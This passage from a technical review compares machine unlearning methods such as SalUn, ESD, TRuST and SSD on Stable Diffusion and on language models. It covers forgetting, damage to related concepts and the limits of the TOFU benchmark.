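SalUn did much less damage than ESD when removing objects, but it forgot less in both tasks. It also scored well below the nearly perfect forgetting it achieved on Imagenette. When SalUn did forget an object, it drew various other objects instead and usually kept the painting style, as expected from a method that pairs the prompt with random alternatives. ESD tended to produce shapes that the classifier labelled as sea or trees.

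Neither SalUn nor ESD could selectively remove a combination such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh. SalUn's forgetting score fell to 42.21%, and it still considerably damaged the model's ability to generate related images. Accuracy was 62.45% for other objects in the same style and 70.93% for the same object in other styles. ESD removed 91.42% of the combinations, but these accuracies fell to 4.88% and 14.72%, respectively. The model should keep both the object and the style, so the forget set and the retain set necessarily share features.

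### A retain set with one kind of picture

To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, Fan and colleagues generated 800 images with the prompt "a photo of a nude person" as the forget set and 800 with "a photo of a person wearing clothes" as the retain set. On a public collection of inappropriate prompts, the model produced fewer nude images after SalUn than after ESD or Forget-Me-Not. But the retain loss covered only clothed people, so nothing directly protected the model's ability to generate landscapes, animals or buildings.

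Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*. They used the same collection of inappropriate prompts and tested quality on captions of everyday scenes. The CLIP score estimates how well a picture matches its prompt (higher is better). SAeUron switches off selected internal features while the model generates an image, and TRuST is the team's own method.

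| Model | Unsafe images (%) | Rise in FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.9 | 0 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 1.47 | 30.7 |
| SAeUron | 2.4 | 0.33 | 30.89 |
| SalUn | 2.0 | 27.31 | 26.2 |
| TRuST | 0.11 | 0.016 | 30.95 |

SalUn removed most of the unsafe images but had the largest rise in FID and the lowest CLIP score of any method in the study. Poor settings could explain some of this, since Mansi and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. The narrow retain set is another likely cause. If they used the published retain set, only the frozen weights protected everyday scenes, and freezing half the weights was not enough.

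Mansi and colleagues blame the fixed mask, which they argue goes out of date as the model changes. They show that the number of selected weights varies after every update, but this is weak evidence. SalUn's median threshold would always select half the weights. With a fixed threshold, the number changes whenever all the gradients grow or shrink together, even if their ranking stays the same.

They also built a version of SalUn that recalculates the mask after each update, and it still needed more than five times as many updates as TRuST. An outdated mask therefore cannot explain the whole difference. TRuST also uses a different loss and selects weights by their effect on the CLIP score. The drawback of recalculating is that it lets different weights change at different times, so every weight may eventually move. SalUn's fixed mask guarantees that half of them keep their original values.

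### Damage to related concepts

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, September 2026) compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion, none of them the researchers' own. They removed dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time, then asked for images of related and unrelated subjects. Retention is the edited model's accuracy divided by the original model's, so 100% means no loss. For SalUn, they used 800 forget images and 800 others and froze half the weights.

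| Method | Forgetting (%) | Related concepts retained (%) | Unrelated concepts retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRuST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

SalUn mainly harmed concepts that resembled the forget set, as with the aquarium fish in the classifier tests. TRuST forgot about as much and retained 18 points more of the related concepts, so much of SalUn's damage was avoidable. STEREO, which also trains against indirect ways of bringing back the forgotten concept, did far more damage.

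However, an owner should expect some of this "damage". The related concepts for "dog" include labradors, beagles and huskies, and a model that still draws these has not forgotten dogs. Those for "horse" include mares and foals, which are horses, and donkeys, which are a fairer test, but the average combines both kinds. A classifier's forget set lists the examples to forget, whereas someone who removes a concept has to decide what the concept includes. Prompts can also imply a subject without naming it, as a request for a jockey at a racetrack implies a horse.

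Wang and colleagues argue that no method can fully avoid this trade-off. They define κ as the fraction of the target's region in the network's internal activations that other concepts also occupy. Suppose that after unlearning, no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε. Their theorem then says that activations for other prompts must shift on average by at least

κ · (1 − ε) / L,

where L limits how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. With their estimate of 0.174 for L and an ε of 0.05, the minimum shift is about 4.4 for horses (κ = 0.81) and 1.5 for castles (κ = 0.27).

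The weakest step in the proof is the assumption that at least a fraction κ of all other prompts falls in the overlap, but κ is a fraction of the target's region. If donkeys are one of 1,000 equally common other concepts and only donkeys overlap with horses, at most 0.1% of the other prompts can fall in the overlap, however large κ is. The bound is more plausible for concepts closely related to the target than for everything else the model can draw.

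SalUn's results fit the theory only loosely. On five additional subjects, the correlation between overlap and the retention of related concepts was −0.2. When SalUn removed horses, it shifted activations for related animals only 0.9 units more than those for castles and cars, the smallest difference among six methods. A mask of weights specific to horses should have produced a more selective shift.

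### Staying close to a language model's original outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. SCRUB's stay-close term carries over directly if tokens replace classes. Training minimises

forget loss + λ · (average KL divergence over all positions in the retain text),

where the divergence compares the original and edited models' probabilities for the next token, and λ sets the strength of the restriction. The forget loss can be gradient ascent or a bounded alternative.

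A small average divergence per token can mean a large change in a long answer. If the retain texts are typical of what the original model would write, the expected divergence for a whole text is the sum over its tokens. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over 300 tokens. The tester should therefore also check complete answers.

The bigger difference from classifiers is in the retain set, which in most classifier tests is all the remaining training data. For a language model, it is usually a small sample of what the model should keep, and someone who has downloaded the model may have no access to the original training data. A KL term computed only on biographies, for example, does not directly protect the model's ability to do arithmetic or write programs.

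An incomplete sample would also distort which weights SSD selects. Suppose a weight has an importance of 0.50 for the forget set and 0.10 for the full training data. The ratio is 5, below SSD's default threshold of 10, so SSD does not change the weight. If the available sample leaves out a subject that depends on this weight, its measured importance might be only 0.02. The ratio then becomes 25, and SSD reduces the weight by 96%. SalUn's mask avoids this error because it uses only the forget set, but SalUn's retain loss still relies on the incomplete sample.

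For language models, selecting weights means ranking them by their gradients or importance on the forget text and updating only the highest-ranked weights. The evidence that this restriction helps is mixed. Lee and colleagues found almost no difference between updating the correct region and a random one, while Boglioni and colleagues found a clear benefit when they had stored the facts to be forgotten in separate weights.

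### What five trained models revealed

Lanyon and colleagues extended their 2025 study of training seeds to TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. They trained five copies of the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and applied the methods in OpenUnlearning, a shared framework for comparing unlearning methods, to each copy. The task was to forget 1% of the authors.

They measured forgetting and utility together. Utility is the harmonic mean of several scores on what the model should keep, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their harmonic mean is 0.25. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the edited model's outputs on the forget set with those of a retrained reference. A higher value means less evidence of a difference.

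For some methods, including gradient ascent, both measures varied widely between the five copies, with some results near opposite ends of the scale. But each copy went through unlearning only once, so the experiment cannot separate differences between the copies from chance in the unlearning. It also compares complete methods, so it does not measure the separate effect of a KL term or a mask.

A high forget quality is also weaker evidence than it appears. One percent of TOFU is 40 questions, 20 for each of two authors. With 40 answers per model, the test rejects a match at the usual 5% level only if the two cumulative distributions differ by about 30 percentage points somewhere, so smaller but important differences can easily go undetected.

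Training one of these models took about ten minutes, so retraining a reference model is practical on TOFU. The model learns about the fictitious authors in a short final stage of training, and the reference only has to repeat that stage without the forgotten authors. For facts learned during the main training, a true reference would have to repeat that training from the beginning. TOFU therefore measures how well a method removes recently added facts, which may be easier to separate from the rest of the model's knowledge.
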